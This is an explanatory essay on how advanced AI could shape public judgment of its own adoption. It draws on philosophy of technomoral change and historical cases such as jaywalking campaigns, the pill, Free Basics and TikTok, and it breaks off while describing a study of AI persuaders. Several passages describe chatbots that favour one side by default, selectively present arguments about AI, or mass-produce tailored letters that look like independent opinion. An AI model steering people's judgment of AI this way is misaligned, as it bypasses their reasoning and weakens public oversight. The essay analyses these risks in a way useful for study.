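# Advanced AI as a technology that can shape how its own adoption is judged

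## What it means for a technology to shape its own evaluation

People decide whether to adopt a technology, and later whether to keep it, by judging what it does for them. Their judgment depends on what they want, the arguments they have heard, and measures such as test scores or accident counts. A technology already in use can change all three, as the motor car and the contraceptive pill did in the twentieth century and social networks have done since. Large language models (LLMs), the artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained on text that run today's chatbots, can also discuss the decision with the people making it.

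### A town votes on AI tutors

In a hypothetical town, schools give every pupil an AI tutor for a year, and then the council asks residents whether to keep it. By then most families have arranged their evenings around the tutor, and parents who used to sit through homework no longer do. In the weeks before the vote, many residents ask a chatbot for the arguments on each side, and a few ask it to write their letter to the council. The council sends every household a results sheet that the tutoring company compiled, and then the town votes to keep the tutors.

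Even if the vote is sound, AI could have affected it through people's preferences, the arguments they encountered, or the measures they relied on. These channels work differently enough that it is useful to consider them separately.

People judge whether adopting a technology was good by their preferences and values, and a year of using it can change these. In an invented example, a family scores two schools out of ten on attainment and on time with human teachers. The school with AI tutors gets 9 for attainment and 4 for human contact, while the family's old school got 5 and 8. If the family gives contact 70% of the weight and attainment 30%, the tutor school scores 5.5 and the old one 7.1. If the weights are swapped, the scores become 7.5 and 5.9, so the family now prefers the tutor school although neither school has changed. If the year with the tutors caused the swap, using them produced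 part of the standard by which the family now approves of them.

A resident who asks a chatbot for the arguments for and against adopting AI receives a selection of them, which may favour one side. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a model can have a default lean, meaning a consistent tilt in its answers that appears without any instruction to persuade.

If the company behind an AI tutor measures results by counting exercises completed in its own product, the score rises whenever the tutor sets easier exercises. An outside exam would be a better measure, though even that could come to favor the tutor if schools tested mostly what it teaches well.

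When a town hires an independent examiner, it fixes the measures but not the arguments or the habits. A general worry that "AI influenced the vote" is therefore of little use until people know which of the three the AI influenced.

### How technologies change moral standards

Philosophers have studied the preference channel most, usually under the name technomoral change, which means a change in moral beliefs, values or practices that a technology brings about. Danaher and Sætra (2022), in *Technology and moral change*, set a fairly demanding test for it. The change has to be systematic rather than a passing lapse, it has to appear across a wide enough population, and people have to describe it in moral language and respond to it with moral emotions such as guilt or pride. A town where neighbours think it neglectful to deny a child a tutor would meet this test, but one where parents simply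 enjoy their free evenings would not. Danaher and Sætra describe what people believe is right, and leave open whether the new beliefs are better than the old.

The technology also does not determine which way beliefs will move. Privacy is the standard example, and *Why Values are Always Apt for Technological Disruption* (2024) describes two opposite views of it. Some observers think surveillance and convenient digital services have made privacy nearly obsolete, since most people give it up when pressed. Others think the same pressure has made it more precious.

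In their wider work, Danaher and Sætra sort the effects by the part of life they touch. In the decisional domain, a technology changes people's options or how burdensome those options are. The mechanical ventilator let hospitals keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, so organs could be preserved for transplant. Doctors and ethicists then had to decide whether that was permissible, and their answer included a new definition of death. The relational domain covers what people expect of one another. Once people carried mobile phones, they could be reached away from home and might have to explain not answering. The perceptual domain concerns how people see a situation. Danaher and Sætra take their example from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argued that obstetric ultrasound encouraged people to see the foetus as an independent moral being and a possible patient by showing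 it as separate from its mother.

That sorting doesn't settle how deep a change goes. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, draw on the American pragmatist John Dewey to address this question. They treat values as tools for judging that people carry over from earlier experience and share to some extent. A new technology creates a situation that feels wrong before anyone can say why. This immediate reaction clashes with the general value people already hold, which prompts an inquiry that may change the value.

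Van de Poel and Kudina call it value dynamism when people do no more than reinterpret a value for the case at hand. Their example is Google Glass, the camera-equipped glasses from 2013. Google promised wearers control over their own data. That idea of privacy did not help the people around the wearer, who could not tell whether the camera was running, so they worked out other meanings of privacy that applied to being looked at in a restaurant or a locker room.

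If a reinterpretation spreads to other situations, it becomes value adaptation. The early internet was built on the assumption that remembering everything was good. Then people began losing jobs over old photographs, and in 2014 European law gave them a right to demand removal of material that misrepresents them. Value emergence is the rarest of the three, since it requires a standard that is not adapted from an older one. Van de Poel and Kudina give sustainability as an example. The word dates from German forestry in 1713, but it became a standard by which people everywhere judge industry and development only in the later twentieth century, with the Brundtland report of 1987 as the landmark.

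They admit that the cases fit the types only roughly. A British law of 1974 already let some old convictions be disregarded, so the right to be forgotten could count as mere dynamism, or as emergence if one stresses what was new about it. The boundaries between the types matter less than the fact that a technology can prompt new standards, as AI already has. In a summary under the same title, van de Poel (2022) describes explainability as a value that people articulated in response to the opacity of machine learning. That standard is awkward for machine learning, so a technology that shapes its own evaluation does not necessarily make it more favourable.

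Van de Poel and Kudina argue that technology changes values only indirectly, by creating unsettling situations that people then interpret. Unlike Google Glass, which took no part in the online arguments about it, a chatbot can contribute to arguments about chatbots.

### Judging before and judging after

One might hope to avoid the problem by picking the right moment to judge. Two well-known arguments suggest that no moment is quite right.

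The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach a person what she could not have known beforehand and also change what she values. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. The standard way to choose rationally is to imagine each outcome, value it and weight that value by its probability. Paul argues that this method does not work here, because the chooser cannot know what the outcome will be worth to her, and her preferences will have changed by the time she finds out. Asking people who have had the experience helps less than one might expect, because they have changed too. A year with an AI tutor changes a person less than parenthood does, and an honest neighbour could describe much of it in advance, but a weaker form of the problem remains. The families who used the tutor know things that the other families do not, but their preferences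 have also changed, so the council cannot draw on their knowledge without also drawing on their new preferences.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology early on, when it cannot yet foresee the effects. By the time the effects are plain, habits, investments and laws have grown up around the technology and make change slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A trial year is a sensible attempt to get round it, but change becomes harder even during the trial, as the school lets its homework clubs lapse and families form their routines. If standards shift as well, the town may no longer mind the effects by the time it can see them. As a modest way forward, Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of Google Glass to observe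 people giving privacy new meanings, and they treat such evidence as a basis for limited anticipation. Anyone who wants to know whether standards shifted has to record them during the shift.

### The claim that AI differs in kind

Everything so far could also apply to other technologies, such as washing machines. Some writers think AI deserves separate treatment, and their reasoning has several steps.

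1. An LLM converses. Driving may change what a driver wants, but nobody can put an objection to a car and get a reply.
2. It adapts to each person. A leaflet gives every household the same text, while a chatbot can fit its answer to the worry a resident has just typed in.
3. People consult it about the very question they are deciding. A resident unsure about AI tutors may well ask an AI product for advice on AI tutors.
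4. People use it almost everywhere, and a few companies supply the leading models, so one tilt can reach voters, journalists and council officers together.
5. A single source can therefore act on preferences, arguments and measures at once, and the advice that would normally help people notice a distortion may come from that same source.
6. No earlier technology combined these features, so AI differs from its predecessors in kind and not only in degree.

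No single author defends the whole chain, but several defend parts of it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled as speculation, asked what would follow if AI tools for persuasion improved faster than people's defences against them. He opened with the writer Wei Dai's prediction of systems that could produce the most convincing arguments available for any conclusion and any target audience, so that joining a discussion would put one's own values at risk. Kokotajlo himself expected slow progress in the tools, some improvement in the defences, and a real but not massive decline in how well people reason together. *Risks from AI persuasion* rates the threat at perhaps a tenth of that from standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, but says it is still worth acting on if good measures are available.

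McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, gives a different reason for concern, one that assumes much less about the technology. The paper starts from research that found AI roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. McKenna worries that a few powerful actors may come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss public questions. A person needs time and labour to write arguments, while a model can produce huge numbers of them within minutes, but only a handful of companies have the resources to build a leading model. McKenna therefore sees a danger even where the companies mean well and the arguments are good, because the companies would still determine which arguments get heard, and how often.

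The step from the fifth claim to the sixth is the weakest part of the reasoning, because each feature of AI has a precedent. Salespeople converse, canvassers adapt to whoever opens the door, and television reached almost every home. Readers have also long relied on a medium for advice about that medium, as when British newspapers covered the Leveson Inquiry of 2011–12 into the British press. AI differs in combining these features and in its place inside the inquiry that van de Poel and Kudina describe. That may be enough for a difference in kind, but it could equally be a difference in degree, and the list above is not enough to settle the question.

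### The case that AI is one more influential technology

Sceptics can point out that every important technology has changed the people who judged it, yet societies still argued about cars and television and sometimes restricted them. A reader replying to Kokotajlo's essay made a related argument that any change in how people discuss things, including better schooling, will alter which values spread. By this reasoning, such shifts give no more cause for alarm about AI persuasion than about better schooling.

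Sceptics also doubt that persuasion can do very much. McKenna, who shares part of the worry, explains that political persuasion usually has small effects. Psychologists such as Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that humans are epistemically vigilant, meaning they have evolved to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart. On this view, listeners' vigilance limits how far even a cleverer speaker can persuade them. McKenna drew on experiments from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since tested this limit by setting newer models against expert human persuaders. Limited attention also constrains persuasion, since a company can generate a thousand arguments for AI tutors overnight but a resident will read only a few. Opponents can use AI as well, so teachers who object to the tutors can have a chatbot draft their leaflet.

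The broadest version of the sceptical case comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, not an agent settling its own future, and that its effects will arrive at the pace at which institutions adopt it, probably over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They write more about the economy and safety than about public opinion. Applied to the town, their view implies that anyone explaining the vote should look at the council, the company and the residents before the software, because the council ordered the tutors and can cancel them.

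The two camps barely disagree about preferences, since both expect use to change what people want, as it did with cars. They disagree about arguments, and about the factual question of whether people keep sources of advice that are independent of the technology. If residents go on asking teachers, neighbours and several competing models, the sceptics' picture is largely accurate. Vigilance is a weaker defence when those sources share a bias. People detect a biased speaker by noticing that the speaker has an interest or is pushing too hard, and a mild bias in an otherwise helpful answer gives neither sign. Even the companies behind the models may not know about it. Burtell and Woodside (2023) observe in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems may persuade people even though nobody designed them to.

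### Influence that improves judgment and influence that bypasses it

Not every change of mind is damage. A parent who opposed the tutors in September and supports them in June may have learned something from watching her son stop dreading mathematics. Another may have heard from a chatbot that children with dyslexia wait months for specialist help, checked, and found it was true. McKenna finds nothing irrational in accepting good arguments from an AI system, since that is updating on evidence. People, like AI systems, get facts wrong and lie.

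Philosophers call one respectable kind of influence rational persuasion. On the account that McKenna borrows from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, one person rationally persuades another when he changes her attitude only by giving her reasons, she changes it because she recognises some of those reasons, and he intends all of this. The intention requirement is hard to apply to AI, which on most views has no intentions. McKenna solves this by assigning the intention to whoever deploys the system. That works for a company running a campaign, but not for a default lean, which changes minds without anyone intending it and so falls outside this definition.

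A wider test is whether the influence would survive the person learning how it worked. The mother whose son stopped dreading mathematics has no reason to reconsider when she learns why she changed her mind. But a resident who learns that the chatbot left out the strongest objection, or that the progress score counted easy exercises, has reason to think again, because the influence depended on his not knowing. Influence that depends on such ignorance bypasses judgment, and it can do so without any false statements.

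The test has trouble with two kinds of case. The first is the slow shift in weights from the invented example, where a family may look back on the whole process, understand it, and endorse it using preferences that the process gave them. The second appears only across the whole town. Each resident may hear a sound argument and respond reasonably, but the residents together hear nine sound arguments for the tutors and one against, when a fair survey would have found five of each. McKenna adds a political difficulty. People who disagree about a policy will usually also disagree about whether the arguments for it were fair, so any rule that permits only fair persuasion will itself be disputed. Procedures that protect collective judgment therefore have to work among people who disagree about what needs protecting.

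### Five questions for any case

Cases of alleged influence differ a good deal in what they show. Five questions help to sort them.

1. Who or what set the direction? A company may instruct its model to favour a product. Training may leave a lean that nobody chose. Or users may push one another along, with the technology as the occasion.
2. Which channel did the influence run through? Evidence that people's preferences moved says nothing about whether their information was slanted, and an honest measure can sit beside a lopsided set of arguments.
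3. Did the effect reach judgments of the technology itself? A chatbot that changes minds about taxation has shown that it can influence people. It has not shown that it influences what they think of chatbots, and evidence of the one often gets passed off as evidence of the other.
4. How large was the effect, and how long did it last? A shift of three percentage points could decide the town's vote if it lasted until polling day. A shift of ten that faded within the week would matter only to residents who voted that week.
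5. Could opponents reach the same people by the same means? If the teachers can put their case to residents through the same chatbots, and get as fair a hearing there as the company does, the town has an ordinary political contest on its hands. If they are left handing out leaflets to people who have already asked the chatbot, it does not.

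## The motor car, the contraceptive pill and Free Basics

Companies tried to shape how the public judged their products before anyone could ask a machine for advice. In the 1920s, American motoring interests supplied arguments about who belonged in the street, and in 2015 Facebook used its login page to recruit defenders of its Free Basics service. The contraceptive pill changed what many people wanted and thought acceptable, mainly through being used. These cases are a useful baseline for AI because they show what can happen without a chatbot.

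### Cincinnati votes on slower cars

In 1920 Bessie Buckley, a schoolteacher in Milwaukee, wrote to her newspaper to ask whether streets were "for commercial and pleasure traffic alone". *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of the word "jaywalker", starts with her letter because the question was still unsettled. Children played in American city streets, vendors sold from pushcarts, and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. Most people, including many motorists, thought that streets were not for fast driving and that anyone who drove faster than the old horse traffic was solely responsible for any resulting harm. This was a problem for the car trade because speed was much of what made a car worth buying.

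Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Speed limits were very low, but police could hardly enforce them, so many people wanted a device called a governor that would stop a car from going too fast. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs in 1926, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them.

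Cincinnati came closest to requiring speed governors. In 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city's population, signed petitions for a local law that would make every car have a governor that shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The proposal went to a public vote that November. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, a single manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, paid the supporters' entire budget of $1,392.66. (Pentlarge had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915.) The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, some of them large corporations.

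Supporters bought quarter-page advertisements to tell readers that their vote might save their children's lives. Opponents bought full pages to warn that the law would put a wall around the city and make it a national joke. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed it, and estate agents predicted that property values would collapse. Opponents also made the good technical objection that a driver could defeat the governor by shifting into neutral and coasting downhill. The law lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012.

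Only a third as many people voted for governors as had signed the petitions. The advertising campaign probably changed some minds, but it may not explain the whole difference. Signing a petition takes less thought than voting, some of the signers may not have been able to vote, and nobody polled the city before and after. The opponents also included a labour council and a doctors' academy, which were not obvious fronts for car dealers. The vote's effect on the industry is clearer. Norton argues that the scare taught the car interests, who called themselves "motordom", that they would have to contest the idea of what a street was for.

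### How "jaywalker" moved the blame

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. People first used the word "jaywalker" for anyone who got in the way of other pedestrians. By 1909, drivers were using it in reply to "joy rider", pedestrians' insult for drivers. Many people found it offensive, and when New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

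In 1920 Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his colleagues that bad publicity over traffic deaths could bring "almost unbearable restrictions", and that city people had to accept that streets were for vehicles. Police orders had not achieved this. In Kansas City, women had used their parasols against policemen who tried to keep them out of the roadway.

Ridicule worked better, and the public safety campaigns of the period gave many opportunities for it. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms, where crowds watched them being lectured on jaywalking. A year later, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been permissible with horse traffic, but "conditions have changed!" In a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown.

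In Los Angeles, a traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft a traffic code, which included fines for jaywalkers. The city council passed the code in late 1924, and other cities copied it. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement and used the time for publicity, including nightly talks on every radio station in town. When enforcement began, police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so offenders had to walk back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. This also kept cases out of court, where judges might have upheld pedestrians' old right to the road.

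The carmakers tried to shape the accident statistics as well as the arguments about cars. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, started an accident news service. Newspapers filled in the chamber's forms, and the chamber used them to assign blame and sent back statistics for the papers to print. The people compiling the statistics therefore had a stake in the result. George Graham, the car executive behind the scheme, announced before any forms had come back that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November of that year Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, was complaining that it had become "the fashion" to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected a smokescreen. In five large newspapers, Norton counted 124 uses of the word in 1924, against 119 articles in all the years up to 1922.

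By 1930 most Americans agreed, gladly or not, that busy streets were mainly for vehicles and that pedestrians who obstructed them were in the wrong. This counts as technomoral change even on a strict definition, because people had come to attach blame and embarrassment to something that once drew no blame.

Historians disagree about how much the industry changed public opinion. According to an older account, Americans simply preferred cars. Scott Bottles, for example, wrote of Los Angeles that "the public decided" to make driving easier. Norton has shown in detail what motordom intended and what it did, but his evidence cannot show how far opinion would have moved anyway. His own account includes other causes. Cars frightened pedestrians off the road, whatever names people called them, and the Los Angeles club's leader admitted that a "motor-minded" population was not hard to persuade. Norton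 also accepts that the friendly coverage in that city's press may have reflected what readers already thought.

Pedestrians answered back with the term "jay driver", and a Michigan couple collected about fifteen warning cards by deliberately crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. "Jay driver" never caught on, partly because a man in an expensive car did not look like a bumpkin and partly because pedestrians had no organisation comparable to motordom, with its national news service, to promote the term.

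Some of the influence would pass the test of whether people would still be persuaded after learning how it worked. A parent who kept her children out of the road because cars might kill them had no reason to change her mind when she learned that a motor club had printed the leaflet. But a newspaper reader who blamed pedestrians because of the accident figures had reason to reconsider once he knew who had compiled them.

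### The pill and sexual morality

The contraceptive pill is the best-known case of a technology that changed preferences through use. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Enovid as a contraceptive in 1960, and by 1965 about 6.5 million American women were taking the pill. The law changed more slowly, and Connecticut banned contraceptives even for married couples until the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1965. The Court extended the same protection to unmarried people in 1972. In many states, a single woman under 21 needed a parent's consent to get the pill until legislatures lowered the age of majority, mostly around 1970.

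Attitudes to sex before marriage also changed over the same period. In 1969 about two-thirds of Americans told Gallup that it was wrong, and four years later fewer than half did. Twenge, Sherman and Wells (2015), in *Changes in American Adults' Sexual Behavior and Attitudes*, tracked these attitudes in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. The share who called premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 42% in the 1980s and 1990s, and to 58% by 2010–12.

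The pill weakened one reason for the old rule, the risk of pregnancy, by giving women a reliable contraceptive that they controlled themselves. Once more people ignored the rule without disaster, it looked less like a moral truth and more like a precaution. This change then affected how people judged the pill. A critic in 1960 could object that it would encourage sex outside marriage, and he may well have been right. By the 1990s sex outside marriage was more common, but the rule against it had weakened, and many people would no longer have seen his prediction as an objection.

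The pill also affected women who never took it. Akerlof, Yellen and Katz (1996) argue in *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Childbearing in the United States* that when contraception and abortion became widely available, a woman who wanted neither found it harder to insist on a promise of marriage before sex, because other women had stopped asking for one. The free choices of some women changed the terms on which others chose.

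It is much less certain how much of this the pill itself caused. Economists have used the uneven state laws as a natural experiment, comparing young women who could get the pill early with women of the same age in other states who could not. Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, found that earlier access went with later marriage and with more women entering professions such as law and medicine. Caitlin Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that legal abortion explains far more of the delay in marriage and motherhood, though she thinks access to the pill probably did fuel the sexual revolution. Both studies measured what women did, not what they thought was right, so neither can settle how much the pill changed moral opinion.

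Timing is another difficulty. Alfred Kinsey's 1953 report, published years before anyone could buy the pill, found that about half of the married women in his sample had had sex before marriage. His sample was far from representative, but behaviour had plainly begun to change before the pill. The attitude surveys started too late to show what people thought before the pill, since Gallup first asked its question nine years after the pill was approved.

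The surveys also show changes that the pill cannot explain. Twenge and her colleagues found that Americans became more accepting of same-sex relationships, where contraception is irrelevant, and less accepting of extramarital affairs, where the pill lowers the risk of pregnancy just as it does before marriage. If a lower risk of pregnancy alone had driven opinion, Americans should have become more accepting of affairs too. The pill probably contributed to the change in attitudes, along with feminism, rising education and weaker churches, but nobody has a convincing estimate of how much.

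The pill's manufacturers wanted to sell it, and neither they nor anyone else had to steer people towards a new sexual morality. The pill is therefore a closer precedent than the car for habits that form around AI without anyone planning them.

### Facebook asks its users to write to the regulator

Free Basics gave people with certain phone contracts free access to Facebook and a small set of websites that Facebook selected. Facebook launched it in India in February 2015, under the name Internet.org, with the phone company Reliance. Gulf News' *Inside story of Facebook’s biggest setback*, a reprint of a Guardian report, describes an early version with 36 bookmarked sites and no rival social network. Critics said the service broke net neutrality, the principle that companies carrying internet traffic should not favour some sites over others.

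Facebook also supplied favourable measures. It said that 40% of the service's users bought a full data plan within a month, but would not release the details needed to check this. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted the wider plan with a Deloitte study of the jobs that internet access would create. Facebook had commissioned the study and provided its data.

The opponents were the first to organise a mass mailing. When the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) began asking about net neutrality in spring 2015, volunteers built a website, Save the Internet, that let people email the regulator. A group of comedians made a video explaining the issue, and more than a million people used the site within two weeks.

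The decisive consultation opened that winter.

1. On 9 December 2015 the regulator published TRAI's *Consultation Paper on Differential Pricing for Data Services* (2015) and invited comments by 30 December, a deadline it later moved to 7 January. It asked whether phone companies should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites, how to protect competition if they were, and how else people might get free access. It did not ask about Free Basics.

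2. Within about a week, Facebook was showing its Indian users a message saying that Free Basics could be banned within weeks without their support. A button let them send the regulator a ready-made email. The Next Web's *Facebook is worried Indian users will revolt against its Free Basics platform* (2015) reproduced its opening, in which the sender declares support for "digital equality". Some users complained that merely lingering on the page made Facebook tell their friends that they had written. The prompt even reached users in the United States and Britain, which Facebook called an accident, as The Next Web's *Facebook asks US and UK users to support Free Basics in India* (2015) reported. People could also register support by placing a missed call, and billboards and full-page newspaper advertisements carried the same appeal.

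3. The regulator counted about 2.4 million comments. TRAI's *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016) breaks them down by source. More than 1.35 million came through an address that Facebook's campaign had set up, identical in content and with only a mobile number to identify each sender. Another 544,000 or so came through Facebook's own mail domain. Together these made up nearly four-fifths of the total. Save the Internet and similar forums accounted for about 484,000.

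4. The regulator objected that the Facebook messages supported a product it had not asked about and left its questions unanswered. It singled out one message from Facebook's mail domain that did address them. It asked Facebook to go back to its users with the actual questions. Facebook replied that it had contacted those who had used its site but could not reach those who had only placed a missed call. According to NDTV's *Trai Disputes Facebook's Claimed Number of Responses to Consultation Paper*, the regulator had not received a single revised response by 7 January.

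5. On 18 January the regulator wrote to Facebook that its campaign amounted to a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", in words that *Indian regulator slams Facebook in row over free Internet* (2016) quotes.

6. On 8 February it issued TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016). Phone companies could no longer set data prices according to content, except for emergency services. Any company that did so would face a penalty of 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million rupees. This ended Free Basics in India.

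Facebook claimed over 11 million supporters in early January and later 16 million, far more than the regulator counted. The Wire's *How Facebook Worked Closely with the Modi Government to Push Free Basics* draws on a 2025 memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy executive, who writes that a technical fault kept most of the emails from arriving. Any missing emails would have had the same text as those that arrived. Wynn-Williams also describes an effort to create support or "at least the appearance of" it. Meta, as the company is now called, dismisses the book as a mixture of old claims and false accusations.

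The opponents had used templates as well, so the regulator was not objecting to templates as such. An interim count in the Deccan Herald found that around 12,000 of 1.83 million messages followed no template. Unlike the supporters' template, the Save the Internet template answered the questions, and the regulator's chairman saw no need to write back to the people who had sent it.

This may not have been quite fair. Someone who clicked after watching a comedy video had not necessarily thought harder than someone who clicked on Facebook's button. A villager who wants free internet access also has an interest that deserves weight, even if he has nothing to say about tariff regulation. The regulator's position makes sense if a consultation exists to collect reasons. If it exists to find out what people want, a million short messages should count for something, although Facebook's wording made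 it hard to know what the senders had understood. Few senders can have learned from the prompt that the regulator was deciding on a general pricing rule.

The ruling dealt with influence over future judgments. Most Indians were not yet online, and the regulator warned that if phone companies chose which sites were free, those sites alone would shape new users' "knowledge and outlook". Someone who had used the internet only through Free Basics would have had little idea of what it left out, and so would have been poorly placed to judge whether the country should keep it.

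### TikTok tells its users to call Congress

TikTok tried something similar in Washington eight years later. On 5 March 2024 members of the US House of Representatives presented a bill that would force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or have it removed from American app stores. On the morning of the committee vote two days later, many American users opened TikTok to a message that Congress was planning a "total ban", with a prompt to call their representative. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to TikTok* (2024) quotes the message at length and calls it deceptive because the bill allowed a sale instead. The Select Committee's leaders had sponsored the bill, so they were hardly neutral, but "total ban" did leave out the option to sell.

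Some offices received as many as 50 calls, according to Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires*. Lawmakers said many of the callers were children. In *Letter to FTC re TikTok*, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi (2024) later asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. TikTok maintained that it had aimed the prompt only at adults. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that afternoon. The full House passed it 352 to 65 the following week, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Members Lead on Protecting Americans’ Data and National Security* (2024).

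TikTok's defeat was less lasting than Facebook's. CBS News reported that Donald Trump attacked the bill on the night of the committee vote. The bill became law that April and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement after returning to office.

### Why the prompts failed

The car interests in Cincinnati had an easier task than Facebook or TikTok in one respect, because the people who read their advertisements also voted on the decision. Facebook and TikTok could reach huge numbers of users, but a few officials made the decisions. Those officials received the users' messages all at once, could see where they came from, and had other sources of advice. The Indian regulator, for example, heard from phone companies, trade associations and 42 other organisations, and held an open discussion in January.

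The messages also contained little that an official could use. A regulator can learn from people who each explain how a rule would affect them, but ten thousand copies of one paragraph mostly show that the organizer has a large mailing list. Calls to Congress carry more weight because members want to know how strongly voters feel, but a call that an app prompted within the last hour is weak evidence of a settled opinion.

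TikTok's campaign also seemed to confirm what the bill's supporters feared, that a company under Chinese influence could use the app to push Americans in a direction of its choosing, because the company used the app to push them to call Congress. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* quotes the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, as saying that the campaign "only exposed the degree" to which TikTok could manipulate a message. Facebook had a similar problem, since its critics accused it of wanting to be a gatekeeper and it responded by putting its appeal in front of everyone who logged in.

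Both companies might have lost just as badly without the prompts. A person involved in the Indian regulator's deliberations told the Guardian that Facebook had not figured much in them, and the regulator had apparently decided on net neutrality before it spent January on the details. In Washington, one committee member said that the House had been working on the issue for over a year.

Other companies have had more success with such campaigns. In July 2015 the ride-hailing company Uber added a mock option to its New York app, named after Mayor Bill de Blasio, to show riders the long waits that it said his proposed limit on new cars would cause. The city dropped the proposal within days. Uber had also lobbied and advertised heavily, so the feature may have contributed little. But it showed riders what they themselves might lose, and it did not flood officials with identical letters. Campaigns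 that go unnoticed rarely become case studies, so the famous failures may make institutions seem better at resisting this kind of pressure than they are.

### What was already there before AI

Several features that can seem peculiar to AI also appear in these cases. American carmakers had influence through all three channels by the mid-1920s, because they supplied arguments and accident figures while daily driving changed what people expected of a street. A few companies could already reach much of a country at once, and TikTok counted 170 million American users when it sent its prompt. Facebook had also written opinions for its users, who could send them by pressing a button.

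None of these technologies could hold a conversation, so people could not ask them whether they were a good idea. Facebook had to interrupt people to make its case for Free Basics, which at least showed them that it wanted something. People who ask a chatbot about AI start the exchange themselves, so they don't get that signal.

The other difference is in how the messages are written. The Indian regulator could recognise Facebook's messages because they were identical and ignored its questions. An LLM can easily remove both signs. It could write a different letter for each of half a million people, answering every question and mentioning the sender's village. If a company organised this, investigators might still notice the timing or the common source. They would have much less to notice if citizens chose to ask a chatbot for help and the chatbot favoured one side by default. The letters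 would arrive on different days from different addresses and look like independent agreement, and their senders would sincerely believe what they had signed.

An official could no longer treat a well-argued letter as a sign that its sender had thought about the matter. That sign was never very reliable, as the Save the Internet templates show, but the regulator used it to decide which comments to take seriously.

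### AI companies' political spending

AI companies have so far put a great deal of effort into political campaigning, as the opponents of Cincinnati's speed governors did. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It started with commitments of more than $100 million, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The committee supports candidates who want light national rules in place of separate state laws. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for developers of the most advanced models. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

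The AI industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. In Cincinnati the car interests outspent one eccentric manufacturer by about five to one, whereas in the American elections of 2026 AI money has paid for arguments on both sides. Voters can therefore hear the case for regulation, though largely in versions that an AI company was willing to fund. They can at least recognise a campaign advertisement as one, and the law requires committees such as Leading the Future to disclose their donors.

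## AI against expert human persuaders

AI companies can pay for campaign advertisements, but their models can also persuade people directly. In the experiments that McKenna drew on, AI models were roughly as persuasive as humans. Researchers have since run a harder test, comparing newer systems with debating champions and professional fundraisers.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

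Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments began in October 2025, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting the data. The first three experiments followed the same steps.

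1. A participant in the UK rated her agreement with a statement about British policy, one of ten in the study, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigned her at random to an AI system or a human, either of which would try to persuade her, or to a control conversation. In the control she chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.
3. The two typed to each other for up to ten turns, typically for about 14 minutes. Nobody told her whether her partner was human.
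4. She rated the statement again. The effect of a persuader is how much further people moved after talking to that persuader than after the control chat, in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale.

Using another chat as the control removes any effect of simply spending a quarter of an hour typing to someone.

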